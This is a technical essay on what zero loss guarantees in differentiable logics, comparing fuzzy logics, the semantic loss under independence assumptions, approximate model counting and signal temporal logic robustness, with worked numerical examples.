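Łukasiewicz logic is unsound because the loss can be zero even when both outputs exceed their limit. Here the two values sum to 1.5, and the operation caps the sum at 1.

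The failure covers a large region. When u and v are equal, the formula has full truth in Łukasiewicz logic for every value up to 9, at which each comparison has the value 0.5. If training starts at (12, 12), where the truth value is 0.8, gradient descent lowers both outputs to about 9. The loss is then zero and training stops, although both outputs are still three times the limit.

Yager logic fails in the same way for every finite p, although the region shrinks as p grows.

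| p | Value that both comparisons need | Largest u = v with full truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 5.49 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 4.56 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 3.43 |

A different scaling would not repair this. Any continuous scaling that gives u ≤ 3 the value 1 at u = 3 must give it more than 0.5 just above 3, and two such values sum to more than 1. Ślusarz and colleagues, for example, define the comparison with the hyperbolic tangent, which makes the value fall off faster. The false formula then has full truth only up to about u = v = 3.55, but it still has it. (Their own worked example gives 5 ≤ 3 the value 0.75, which fits the quotient above. The tangent gives 0.04.)

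An "or" is safe if it returns 1 only when at least one of its parts has the value 1. Gödel logic meets this condition because its "or" takes the maximum, which is always one of the two values. Product logic also meets it, because 1 minus the value of "x or y" is (1 − x)(1 − y), which is zero only if one factor is zero. The DL2 proof uses the same property of multiplication. Łukasiewicz and Yager logic don't meet the condition. "x or y" has the value 1 in Łukasiewicz logic whenever x + y is at least 1, and in Yager logic whenever xᵖ + yᵖ is at least 1, so it can be 1 even if both x and y are below 1.

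In Łukasiewicz logic, joining copies of a false formula with "or" can even produce full truth. The formula "(5 ≤ 3) or (5 ≤ 3)" means the same as 5 ≤ 3, but its value is 1 instead of 0.75. In product logic, repetition also raises the value, to 0.999 for five copies, but never to 1.

In all four logics, "and" has the value 1 only if both parts do, because its value is never higher than the lower of theirs. A specification that joins comparisons only by "and", such as the conclusion of the robustness specification, is therefore exact in each of them. Exactness again does not determine the slope. The Łukasiewicz "and", which is the Probabilistic Soft Logic expression that Fischer and colleagues criticised, becomes flat as soon as the parts' shortfalls from 1 add up to 1, as they do with twenty comparisons at 0.95 each.

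### Why Gödel and product logic are sound

If the language includes negation, the soundness proof has to show together that a formula with value 1 is true and that a formula with value 0 is false. Negation swaps the two values, so the induction for each claim depends on the other. Ślusarz and colleagues use this double induction, but they conclude that formulas are provable or refutable in LJ rather than true or false.

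For an atom, both claims hold because the value is 1 exactly when the comparison is true. If "not φ" has the value 1, then φ has the value 0, so φ is false and "not φ" is true. If "not φ" has the value 0, then φ has the value 1, so φ is true and "not φ" is false. If "φ and ψ" has the value 1, both parts have the value 1, so both are true and so is "φ and ψ". If it has the value 0, at least one part has the value 0, because a minimum or product of nonzero values is nonzero. That part is false, so "φ and ψ" is false. "Or" works the same way with 0 and 1 exchanged.

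Two of these steps fail in Łukasiewicz logic. Its "or" can be 1 when neither part is 1, and its "and" can be 0 when neither part is 0, for example when both are 0.25.

### True formulas without full truth

For formulas without negation, Gödel and product logic are also complete, and therefore exact. True comparisons have the value 1, and, as in ordinary logic, a conjunction is true if both its parts are, and a disjunction is true if at least one part is, with 1 as the value for true.

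Adding negation breaks completeness. The counterexample from 2023, "not (5 ≤ 3)", is true but has the value 0.25. This happens because negation is computed as 1 − x, which is 1 only if x is 0, and a false comparison between positive numbers always has a value above 0. Training therefore has a target that the network can never reach. If u is above 3, the loss 1 − t for "not (u ≤ 3)" is 6/(u + 3), which is 0.75 at u = 5, 0.1 at u = 57 and 0.01 at u = 597. The formula holds as soon as u exceeds 3, but gradient descent keeps increasing u without end.

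The DL2 remedy also works here. Ślusarz and colleagues define a < b as "(a ≤ b) and (a ≠ b)", where a ≠ b has the value 1 if the numbers differ and 0 if they are equal. Rewriting "not (u ≤ 3)" as 3 < u raises its value at u = 5 from 0.25 to 1. If one moves every negation inwards to the comparisons in this way, Gödel and product logic are exact for the whole language of "and", "or" and "not". The drawback is the same jump at u = 3 that DL2 has for strict inequalities.

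Changing the negation operation is less successful. The 2026 journal version takes its connectives from an algebraic theory in which the natural negation for Gödel and product logic maps 0 to 1 and every other value to 0. Affeldt and colleagues prove that applying this negation twice need not return the original value. With scaled comparisons, 5 ≤ 3 has the value 0.75, so "not (5 ≤ 3)" has the value 0 although it is true. Negating again gives 1, so "not not (5 ≤ 3)" has full truth although it is false. Gödel and product logic are therefore both unsound with this negation.

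The opposite convention, where "not φ" has the value 0 when φ has the value 1, and has the value 1 otherwise, would be exact. But it returns only 0 or 1, so it has no slope. The same is true of the only exact negation available to DL2.

### The choice of implication

The implications in the table of connectives all equal "(not φ) or ψ". The 2026 paper instead uses the residual implication, which is derived from "and". If φ has value x and ψ has value y, the value of "φ implies ψ" is the largest z for which "x and z" is at most y. This value is 1 whenever the conclusion is at least as true as the premise (x ≤ y). Otherwise it is y in Gödel logic, y/x in product logic and 1 − x + y in Łukasiewicz logic, where the two definitions coincide.

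The formula "not (5 ≤ 3) implies (5 ≤ 3)" is false, because its premise is true and its conclusion is false. With 1 − x as negation, the premise has the value 0.25 and the conclusion 0.75. The residual implication is therefore 1 in all four logics, and the loss is zero. If implication is instead defined as "(not φ) or ψ", the formula has the value 0.75 in Gödel logic and 0.9375 in product logic. The running example has the same values at (5, 5), because negating the premise again gives 5 ≤ 3.

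A false formula can have the value 1 even in a language without "not", because implications can be nested. For example, "((5 ≤ 3) implies (9 ≤ 3)) implies (5 ≤ 3)" is false, because the inner implication is true (its premise is false) and the final conclusion is false. The comparison 5 ≤ 3 has the value 0.75, and 9 ≤ 3 has the value 0.5. The inner residual implication is then 0.5 in Gödel logic, 0.67 in product logic and 0.75 in Łukasiewicz logic. None of these is above 0.75, the value of the final conclusion, so the outer implication is 1 in all three logics.

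Both examples depend on a premise that is true but has a value below 1. If a premise contains only comparisons joined by "and" or "or", its value is 1 whenever it is true. When the premise has value 1, the implication can reach 1 only if the conclusion does. The robustness specification has such a premise, so the residual implication is sound for it.

The residual implication is still incomplete, because it can give a true formula a value below 1. At an input outside the allowed region, the premise is false, so the formula is true whatever the network does. But if the premise has the fuzzy value 0.9 there and the conclusion has 0.5, the implication has the value 0.5 in Gödel logic and 0.56 in product logic. Training would then penalise the network at an input that the specification doesn't cover. "(Not φ) or ψ" has the same defect. Fischer and colleagues avoid it by projecting every input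 back into the allowed region.

### The published verdicts and their corrections

The 2023 paper lists Gödel and product logic as sound, Łukasiewicz and Yager logic as unsound, and all of them as incomplete. For Łukasiewicz logic, Ślusarz and colleagues point to the implication, which is 1 whenever the premise's value is no higher than the conclusion's. An inductive proof therefore cannot infer the values of the implication's parts from its own value. This explains why their proof fails, but it is not a counterexample. The running example at (5, 5) is a counterexample that uses no implication. It also refutes soundness in that paper's sense, because LJ cannot prove a false formula.

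Their conclusion that Gödel logic is sound holds for the implication max(1 − x, y) but would be wrong for the residual implication. Soundness thus depends on the choice of connectives, and two papers can use the name "Gödel logic" for different sets of connectives.

Affeldt and colleagues show that Yager logic, which the group had at first wrongly taken to be sound, is unsound because it generalises the unsound Łukasiewicz logic. Their computer check also revealed that the group had never proved that their scaled comparisons stay between 0 and 1, having thought it obvious. This bound depends on the outer maximum in the formula. For 5 ≤ −3, the share is 8/2 = 4, so without that maximum the truth value would be −3.

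The 2024 theorem from this work covers Gödel and product logic with the comparisons ≤ and =, the connectives "and" and "or", and 1 − x as negation. The language does not include implication.

The 2026 journal version does not extend the theorem. Affeldt and colleagues now call the property "adequacy relative to Boolean logic" and leave it to future work, because comparisons between real numbers have a "non-trivial effect" on it. They mention that Łukasiewicz logic lacks the property. The 2024 theorem does not hold for the new definitions of Gödel and product logic, and the double negation of 5 ≤ 3 is a counterexample.

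The journal version also gives each fuzzy logic two versions of "and" and "or": the minimum and maximum, which all four logics share, and the logic's own pair from the table of connectives. In Łukasiewicz logic, the running example at (5, 5) has the value 0.75 with the maximum and 1 with the logic's own "or". Someone translating a specification has to choose between them, and only the maximum is safe.

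According to the same paper, fuzzy logics are well known to be adequate when there are no comparisons. A simple argument supports this if adequacy concerns formulas that have the value 1 for every assignment of truth values to their atoms. Such a formula has the value 1 whenever its atoms are all 0 or 1, where fuzzy and ordinary logic agree, so it is always true in ordinary logic. But a network supplies only one assignment, and for training we need to know what a value of 1 means for that assignment. The argument also fails for comparisons between fixed numbers. In Łukasiewicz logic, for example, "(5 ≤ 3) or (5 ≤ 3)" always has the value 1 even though it is false.

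The paper proves that established proof rules for Gödel, product and Łukasiewicz logic are sound, which lets us infer a numerical value from a proof. For training, however, we need to infer from a numerical value that the formula is true.

### Rounding network outputs at 0.5

When the atoms are network outputs, a formula's truth value is rarely exactly 1, because classifiers usually produce outputs strictly between 0 and 1, and Gödel and product logic then never reach 1. A more useful test is to round each output, to true if it is above 0.5 and false if it is below, and check whether the rounded outputs satisfy the formula.

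In Gödel logic with 1 − x as negation, a truth value above 0.5 guarantees that the rounded values satisfy the formula. The proof is another double induction, which establishes this together with the claim that a formula with a value below 0.5 is false after rounding.

- For a single output, both claims restate the rounding rule.
- "Not φ" is above 0.5 exactly when φ is below 0.5, and the other way round.
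- "φ and ψ" is above 0.5 only if both parts are, so both are true. If it is below 0.5, then so is at least one part, and that part is false.
- "φ or ψ" is above 0.5 only if at least one part is, and below 0.5 only if both parts are.

The implication max(1 − x, y) needs no extra case because it is built from "not" and "or". The converse also holds if no output is exactly 0.5. The value t of a Gödel formula is always one of the outputs or 1 minus one of them, so it cannot be 0.5 either. The rounded outputs then satisfy the formula exactly when t is above 0.5, which means that the loss is below 0.5 if it is defined as 1 − t, or below about 0.69 if it is defined as −log t. A value of exactly 0.5 does not guarantee that the formula is satisfied, because the contradiction "x and not x" has that value when the output x is 0.5.

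None of this applies to scaled comparisons, since the false comparison 5 ≤ 3 has the value 0.75. The formula "not A implies A", which was a counterexample for the residual implication, causes no error here. If the output A is 0.75, it rounds to true, which makes the formula true. The residual implication still causes errors under a negation. If A is 0.4 and B is 0.3, "A implies B" has the value 0.3 in Gödel logic, and "not (A implies B)" has the value 0.7. But A and B both round to false, so the implication is true and its negation is false.

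In Łukasiewicz logic, a formula can be fully true but become false when the outputs are rounded. If three outputs are 0.34 each, "A or B or C" has the value min(1.02, 1) = 1, but all three round to false. Two outputs below 0.5 are not enough to make a disjunction fully true, because their sum is below 1. In Yager logic with parameter p, it takes more than 2ᵖ outputs below 0.5. With p = 2, five outputs at 0.45 are enough.

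In product logic, "or" reaches 1 only when one of the outputs does, but any lower threshold for satisfaction depends on the length of the formula. Two outputs at 0.4 give "A or B" the value 0.64, and ten such outputs give 0.994, although each output rounds to false. If none of n outputs is above 0.5, "or" can be as high as 1 − 0.5ⁿ. To guarantee that at least one output rounds to true, the value must therefore be above 0.75 for two outputs, 0.875 for three and about 0.999 for ten. The value 0.64 is still meaningful as the probability that at least one of two independent events happens when each has probability 0.4.

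## What does zero loss guarantee when truth values are probabilities?

The semantic loss treats each network output as the probability that a yes/no statement is true. It equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the whole formula is true, so it is zero exactly when that probability is 1. Equivalent formulas have the same loss. Unless the formula is always true, independent outputs can give zero loss only when some of them are exactly 0 or 1. Computing the loss exactly can take exponential time, and some approximations can give zero loss when the probability is below 1.

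### The semantic loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, define the loss for a formula φ over yes/no variables, where the network gives variable i the probability pᵢ:

L(φ) = −log (total probability of all assignments that satisfy φ)

An assignment makes each variable true or false. The assignment's probability is the product of pᵢ for every true variable and 1 − pᵢ for every false one. For example, let φ be "exactly one of a and b is true", where a is true with probability 0.7 and b with probability 0.2.

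| a | b | Probability | Is φ true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | no |
| true | false | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | yes |
| false | true | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | yes |
| false | false | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | no |

The formula φ holds with probability 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62, so the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.48. The slope of this probability with respect to a is the probability that φ holds if a is true minus the probability that it holds if a is false, which is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The slope with respect to b is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Gradient descent therefore raises a and lowers b, towards the more probable of the two solutions.

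The loss is zero only if the satisfying assignments have total probability 1, so every violating assignment must have probability 0. If all outputs are exactly 0 or 1, a single assignment has probability 1. The loss is then 0 if that assignment satisfies φ and infinite if it doesn't, so it is exact for such outputs. For outputs in between, zero loss means that φ holds with probability 1, rather than that φ is true. If every output lies strictly between 0 and 1, every assignment has a positive probability, so the loss is positive unless φ is always true, and training can only approach zero.

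The definition has no rule for scoring a numerical comparison such as u ≤ 3. For a given u, the comparison has probability 1 or 0, so the loss would be as flat as the indicator loss.

### Equivalent formulas

The total in the definition depends only on which assignments satisfy the formula, so equivalent formulas have the same loss for any given probabilities. DL2 and most fuzzy logics lack this property. Xu and colleagues derive the property from the axiom that if φ implies ψ, the loss of φ must be at least the loss of ψ. Equivalent formulas imply each other, so their losses must be equal. Together with their other axioms, this axiom determines the semantic loss up to a constant factor.

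The formula "a or not a", which is always true, shows how semantic loss differs from product fuzzy logic. At a = 0.5, product logic gives the formula a truth value of 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75, so it penalises the network's uncertainty with a loss of −log 0.75, or about 0.29. The 0.25 would be the probability that both parts are true if they were independent, but a and "not a" are never true together. Semantic loss adds the probabilities of the two cases, 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the loss is 0.

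The two methods agree if each variable occurs only once in the formula. Both give "a or b" the value 0.76 at a = 0.7 and b = 0.2. But "exactly one of a and b", written as "(a or b) and not (a and b)", repeats its variables, and product logic gives it 0.76 × 0.86 = 0.65 instead of 0.62.

This dependence on wording can make training ineffective. Xu and colleagues tried two fuzzy encodings of the rule that an image belongs to exactly one class. The first had the value 1 for every output, and the second stayed within 0.01 of 1, so neither gave the network anything useful to learn from.

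### High probability and rounded outputs

Suppose three outputs are 0.4 each and the formula is "a or b or c". Only the all-false assignment violates it, and its probability is 0.6³ = 0.216, so the formula holds with probability 0.784 and the loss is about 0.24. But rounding at 0.5 sets all three to false and violates the formula, as it can in product logic. This happens because 0.784 is the probability that a randomly drawn assignment satisfies the formula, while rounding always picks the most probable assignment, which here violates it.

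Outputs with a lower loss can round to a worse answer. The outputs 0.6, 0 and 0 have a loss of 0.51, more than twice as high, but they round to an assignment that satisfies the formula.

At exactly zero loss, rounding the probabilities always gives an assignment that satisfies the formula. Each rounded value has a probability of at least 0.5, so the rounded assignment has a positive probability, and at zero loss every assignment with positive probability satisfies the formula.

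### Which independent outputs reach zero loss?

*On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a traffic light whose red and green lamps must not both be on. If the network gives the lamps independent probabilities r and g, the rule holds with probability 1 − r × g. The loss is zero only if r = 0 or g = 0.

Suppose the image shows that exactly one lamp is on but not which one. A sensible belief gives "only red" and "only green" a probability of 0.5 each, so the rule holds with probability 1. Independent outputs cannot express this belief, because setting r = g = 0.5 also gives "both on" a probability of 0.25, and the loss is 0.29. The loss reaches zero only if r or g is 0, although the image doesn't show which lamp is off.

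An implicant is a choice of values for some of the variables that makes the formula true whatever the others are. For example, "red is off" is an implicant of the traffic-light rule. Van Krieken and colleagues prove the general result that independent outputs reach zero loss if and only if the outputs equal to 0 or 1 form an implicant. Every other output is strictly between 0 and 1, so its variable can be true or false, and because the outputs are independent, every combination of these values has a positive probability. Zero loss requires all these combinations to satisfy the formula, so the fixed values must form an implicant.

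| Formula | Smallest implicants | Zero loss requires |
|---|---|---|
| a or not a | the empty one | nothing |
| a or b or c | a; b; c | at least one output at 1 |
| not (r and g) | not r; not g | at least one output at 0 |
| exactly one of a and b | a and not b; b and not a | one output at 1, the other at 0 |

The loss is still sound, because zero loss means that the formula holds with probability 1. However, the theorem shows that minimising the loss pushes some outputs towards certainty, whether or not the data justify it.

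The loss can also be hard to minimise when the network outputs an independent probability for each variable. For "exactly one of a and b", the loss is zero only at two opposite corners of the square of possible outputs, so a network that settles in the wrong corner has to increase its loss to reach the other. If the network instead gives a separate probability to each assignment, the loss is convex in those probabilities, and any division of the total probability among the satisfying assignments gives zero loss. This requires 2ⁿ probabilities for n variables.

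Independent outputs can become dependent when we condition on the formula. For example, at r = g = 0.5, conditioning on the traffic-light rule gives each of the three allowed combinations a probability of one third. Van Krieken and colleagues answer this objection by pointing out that training doesn't stop there, because the loss is still 0.29.

### Is independence the real problem?

In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) blame the training data instead. They point out that van Krieken and colleagues trained only on examples where the formula holds. The full loss also has a term, −log(1 − P), for each example labelled as a violation, where P is the probability that the formula holds.

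One experiment tested this with traffic lights made of handwritten digits, where 1 means a lamp is on and 0 means it is off. The labels indicated only whether each pair was allowed. Two networks with independent outputs learned to read the digits almost perfectly when the training data included forbidden pairs. When those pairs were left out, the networks classified both lamps as off for every image, even when both were on.

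The experiment shows that independence need not produce wrong answers, but it is consistent with the theorem because the trained outputs still approach 0 or 1. They approach the correct values because the examples include forbidden pairs, and a pair is forbidden only if both digits are 1. A specification that should hold for every input provides no such examples, so the evidence has to come from ordinary labels.

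Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) replied in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* with a task in which a network can avoid violations and still misread its inputs. The network sees two digits, each 0 or 1, and is told only whether they differ. All 20 runs with independent outputs solved the task, but 11 of them read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. A wrong reading that still satisfies the formula is called a "reasoning shortcut".

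A network with one output for each of the four digit pairs can express the ambiguity, but it needs a loss other than the semantic loss to learn it, because an even split over the allowed pairs and a confident guess at one of them both have zero semantic loss. The gap between this network's confidence and its accuracy on the digits averaged 45 percentage points with the semantic loss and 7 when the training target was an even split, compared with 55 for independent outputs. However, on the traffic-light task, the network trained on the even split classified only 76% of the digits correctly, while independent outputs trained with the semantic loss reached 99.9%.

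*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that starts with all variables hidden and reveals them over several steps. It treats variables as independent within a step, but each step depends on the values already revealed. After drawing "red is on", for example, it can give green a probability of 0. Training uses an upper bound on minus the log-probability of the correct answer, so a bound of zero would guarantee that the correct answer has probability 1. But in practice, the training loss weights the bound's three terms separately and approximates one of them, which removes this guarantee.

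The November 2026 workshop paper *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* largely reconciles the two sides. In it, Marra, Genevès and colleagues describe independence as a modelling choice. DeepProbLog, a language that combines neural networks with probabilistic rules, starts from independent random choices but can express dependence through shared causes, such as one random choice that decides which lamp is on. The limits that van Krieken and colleagues proved apply whenever a model treats its outputs as independent.

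### The cost of exact evaluation

A formula with 30 variables has about a billion assignments. Adding up the probabilities of the satisfying ones is called weighted model counting, and it is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

Xu and colleagues reduce the computation by compiling the formula into a circuit. The branches of each "or" in the circuit exclude one another, so their probabilities can be added. The parts of each "and" share no variables, so their probabilities can be multiplied. The result is the formula's exact probability. For example, "a or b" becomes "a or (not a and b)", which has probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76 when a has probability 0.7 and b has probability 0.2. The calculation takes time proportional to the circuit's size, but Marra and colleagues warn that the circuit can grow exponentially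 with the size of the formula.

*On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt, 2024) shows that computing the gradients of the probability is as hard as computing the probability itself. Even approximating them to within a fixed relative error, with high confidence, is NP-hard in general. Random sampling works badly early in training, when satisfying assignments may be extremely rare. In the paper's test on adding four-digit numbers, sampled gradients became accurate only after about 700 training steps, once the network was making confident predictions.

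### What approximate counting does to the guarantee

An approximation that never exceeds the true probability keeps the loss sound, because it can equal 1 only if the true probability does. Some systems compute such a lower bound by keeping only the k most probable proofs of a formula, but this can make the loss incomplete. For example, "(a and b) or (a and not b)" has probability 1 when a has probability 1 and b has probability 0.5, but each of its two proofs has probability 0.5, so with k = 1 the loss is 0.69 instead of 0.

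Sampling has the opposite defect, because the estimated loss can be 0 even when the formula is not certain. If the formula is certain, every sampled assignment satisfies it, so the estimate is always 0. But if the outputs give a, b and c a probability of 0.4 each, ten random assignments will all satisfy "a or b or c" about 9% of the time, and the estimate will be 0 then too.

*DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès et al., 2026) computes a lower and an upper bound on a formula's probability together. Its search starts with the bounds 0 and 1 and fixes one variable at a time. Take "a or b or c", where each variable is independently true with probability 0.4. Every assignment where a is true satisfies the formula, so the lower bound rises to 0.4. Assignments where a is false and b is true add 0.24, raising it to 0.64. If the search stops there, the bounds are 0.64 and 1, and the true probability is 0.784.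 A loss based on the upper bound would be unsound, because it would already be 0 although the true probability is below 1. The midpoint, 0.82, is safer because it can equal 1 only if both bounds do.

| Value used as the probability | Does zero loss imply probability 1? | Does probability 1 imply zero loss? |
|---|---|---|
| k most probable proofs | yes | not always |
| Share of random samples that satisfy φ | no | yes |
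| Lower bound or midpoint of a stopped search | yes | not always |
| Upper bound of a stopped search | no | yes |
| Estimate with up to 10% relative error | no, only at least 0.91 | not always |
| Product logic on an "and" of clauses | yes | yes |

The last row assumes that each clause is an "or" that uses no variable twice. Product logic then computes each clause's probability correctly but wrongly treats the clauses as independent. This error can change the value of the loss but not when it is zero, because the whole formula has probability 1 exactly when every clause does.

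Valentin and colleagues found that stopping early cut the reasoning time per training example from 6.1 to 0.27 seconds on sums of two four-digit numbers, while accuracy fell only from 83.2% to 82.7%. When the time limit was too short to resolve most examples, accuracy dropped to zero. Their method still assumes independent outputs.

*EM-NeSy* (Seibt, De Raedt and Marra, 2026) avoids differentiating the approximation. It computes the probability that each variable is true given that the formula holds, then trains the network towards those values. In the first example, the targets would be about 0.90 for a and 0.10 for b. Exact targets give the same gradient as the semantic loss, but approximate ones change it.

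Maene and colleagues tested whether approximations can guide training. They compared approximate gradients with exact ones on formulas from model-counting competitions, using a similarity score that equals 1 when the two point in the same direction. Gradients from product logic averaged between 0.54 and 0.64. A standard sampling method scored close to 0 even with 10,000 samples, because it rarely found a satisfying assignment. They then tried to minimise the loss on 33 easier formulas that had fewer than 1,000 variables each and that exact solvers could easily handle. None of the fast approximations they tested succeeded consistently.

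## What does the sign of signal temporal logic robustness guarantee?

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for requirements on signals, which are quantities that change over time. If the standard robustness value of an STL formula is positive, the signal satisfies the formula, and if it is negative, the signal violates it. If the value is zero, the signal may satisfy or violate the formula, so a loss that reaches zero there can be zero even when the signal violates the formula. Requiring a positive margin prevents this but penalises signals that satisfy the formula only narrowly. In work on differentiable logics, "STL" usually refers only to a particular formula for "and" whose sign agrees with that of the standard one.

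### Scoring a signal

An STL formula combines comparisons between signal values, such as a robot's position or the voltage in a circuit, using "and", "or", "not" and temporal operators. Each temporal operator has a time window. "Always φ" holds if φ holds at every moment in the window, and "eventually φ" holds if φ holds at one or more of them. "φ until ψ" holds if ψ holds at some moment in the window and φ holds from now up to and including that moment.

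A yes-or-no answer hides how narrowly a signal complies. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, consider the requirement that a signal which drops below −10 must rise above 10 within two time units. They plot two signals that both comply, but one of them only just does, and a little noise turns it into a violation. The robustness value, written ρ, distinguishes the two. These are the rules for computing it:

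| Formula | Value of ρ at time t |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | b − a |
| not φ | −ρ(φ) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| φ or ψ | the larger of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| always φ | the smallest ρ(φ) in the window |
| eventually φ | the largest ρ(φ) in the window |
| φ until ψ | for each time t′ in the window, take the smaller of ρ(ψ) at t′ and the lowest ρ(φ) from t to t′; then take the largest result |

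The running example, (u ≤ 3) or (v ≤ 3), scores −2 at (u, v) = (5, 5) because each comparison scores 3 − 5 = −2. At (3, 5) it scores 0, the larger of 0 and −2.

The temporal operators work the same way across moments. Take a signal x measured once a second:

| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| ρ of x ≤ 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
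| ρ of "x ≤ 3 now or one second later" | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | |

"Always x ≤ 3" has the value −1, the lowest number in the third row, because x exceeds the limit by 1 at time 2. The weaker requirement "always, from time 0 to 4, eventually within one second, x ≤ 3" allows x to exceed 3 as long as it comes back within a second. Its value is 0.5, the lowest number in the last row, and the signal satisfies it.

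### The sign theorem

For every STL formula and every signal, a positive ρ implies that the signal satisfies the formula, and a negative ρ implies that the signal violates it. The double induction for Gödel logic and rounded outputs also proves this theorem, with 0 in place of 0.5 as the dividing line. The steps for "and" and "or" carry over because the operations are again the minimum and maximum, and the step for "not" carries over because changing the sign swaps the values above and below 0. Only the comparisons and the temporal operators need new steps:

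- If a ≤ b scores above 0, then b is greater than a and the comparison is true. If it scores below 0, then b is less than a and it is false.
- "Always" is an "and" over the moments in the window, "eventually" is an "or" over them, and "until" combines the two.

In continuous time, a window contains infinitely many moments, so ρ may approach a lowest or highest value without reaching it. The rules then use the greatest lower bound and the least upper bound. The proof still works, because a least upper bound above 0 means the value is above 0 at some moment, and a least upper bound below 0 means the value is below 0 at every moment.

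The numerical rule and the true-or-false rule must also cover the same moments. The rules for "until" printed in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) do not. The true-or-false rule requires φ to hold up to and including a moment when ψ holds, but the numerical rule leaves out φ's value at that last moment. Suppose φ scores 1 and then −1 at two successive measurements, and ψ scores −1 and then 1. The printed numerical rule gives "φ until ψ" the value 1, although the formula is false. The rule in the table above includes the last moment and gives −1.

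### How much the size of the value guarantees

Fainekos and Pappas define the "robustness degree" of a signal as its distance from the nearest signal with the opposite truth value, with a minus sign if the signal violates the formula. Computing this distance directly would require a search through all possible signals. The rules in the table are much easier to compute, and Fainekos and Pappas prove that the magnitude of the resulting ρ never exceeds the distance. So if ρ is 0.5, every signal that differs from the original by less than 0.5 at all times also satisfies the formula.

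For example, adding 0.4 to every measurement in the signal above lowers ρ for the weaker requirement from 0.5 to 0.1, so the signal still complies. Adding 0.6 lowers ρ to −0.1, and the signal no longer complies because x is above 3 at times 2, 3 and 4.

The rules can greatly understate the distance. The formula "(x ≤ 3) or (x ≥ 3)" is always true, so no signal violates it and its robustness degree is infinite. But its ρ is |x − 3|, which is 2 at x = 5 and 0 at x = 3.

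The size of ρ, but not its sign, can also depend on how one writes the comparison. Donzé and Maler allow any atom of the form f(x) ≥ 0 and use f(x) as the score, whereas Fainekos and Pappas use the distance from x to the boundary of the region where the atom holds. Both methods score u ≤ 3 as 3 − u. Rewriting the atom as 10 × (3 − u) ≥ 0 multiplies Donzé and Maler's score by ten but doesn't change the distance. Donzé and Maler's guarantee is therefore about changes in f(x), not in x.

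Neither version protects against changes in timing. Donzé and Maler compare several signals against the requirement that x be positive at some moment in a window. The signals have the same ρ because they reach the same peak inside the window, but one peaks just before the window closes, so a slight delay would make it violate the requirement. Donzé and Maler propose a separate "time robustness", which measures how far the times at which comparisons become true or false can shift without affecting the result.

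### Why zero decides nothing

The equality a = b scores −|a − b|, so "3 = 3" and its negation both score 0, although only the first is true. No rule based only on the score can classify both correctly.

Strict inequalities cause the same problem. At u = 3, both u ≤ 3 and its negation, 3 < u, score 0. Moving negation inwards, as DL2 does, doesn't help by itself, because the strict inequality still scores 0 when its two sides are equal. To fix this, its score would have to jump to a negative number when the sides are equal, much as DL2 adds ξ to its loss.

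A contradiction can have robustness 0. The formula "(x < 3) and (3 < x)" is never true, but its robustness is −|x − 3|, which is 0 at x = 3. The always-true formula "(x ≤ 3) or (x ≥ 3)" also has robustness 0 at x = 3.

If a formula contains only "and", "or" and comparisons of the form a ≤ b or a = b, a score of zero means that it is true. Each comparison scores at least 0 exactly when it holds. "And" takes the minimum of its parts' scores, which is at least 0 exactly when all of them are, and "or" takes the maximum, which is at least 0 exactly when some part's score is. The same is true of the temporal operators if the window contains finitely many moments, but it can fail if there are infinitely many. Fainekos and Pappas point out that the signal e^(−t) falls towards 0 without reaching it, so it never satisfies "eventually x ≤ 0". The score of x ≤ 0 at time t is −e^(−t), whose least upper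 bound is 0, so the formula scores 0 even though it is false and contains no negation.

Published statements of the theorem are often wrong when the robustness ρ is 0. Donzé and Maler write that the truth value is the sign of ρ, with the sign of 0 counted as positive. In *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020) call a robustness value sound if it is at least 0 if and only if the signal satisfies the formula, and they say the standard rules have this property. Both papers include negation in their language, so both statements are wrong at zero, though correct everywhere else.

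### Turning the value into a loss

Robustness increases as a signal gets closer to compliance, so a loss has to negate it. The obvious choice is the hinge max(−ρ, 0), which is 2 for the running example at (5, 5). For formulas built only from "and", "or" and comparisons a ≤ b, this hinge equals the variant of the DL2 loss that takes the maximum of the parts' losses for "and" and the minimum for "or". That variant has the same zeros as DL2, so the hinge is exact for these formulas.

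With negation or strict inequalities, the hinge remains complete, because a satisfied formula never has a negative ρ. But it is no longer sound, because it is zero at ρ = 0, where the formula may be false. Although ρ is rarely exactly 0 at a randomly chosen point, training can end there because it approaches this boundary from the violating side and stops when the slope becomes zero. Suppose the requirement is 3 < u, training starts at u = 2, and each step raises u by 0.25. After four steps, u is exactly 3 and the loss is 0, so training stops with the requirement still false.

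For the contradiction "(x < 3) and (3 < x)", the hinge loss is |x − 3|, so gradient descent can reach zero loss at x = 3 even though no x satisfies the specification. The DL2 loss for a contradiction can come arbitrarily close to zero but never reaches it.

The standard fix is to choose a margin m above 0 and use the loss max(m − ρ, 0), which is zero exactly when ρ is at least m. Every such ρ is positive, so the loss is sound for the whole language, including negation. With the standard rules, zero loss also guarantees that the formula remains satisfied under any disturbance smaller than m.

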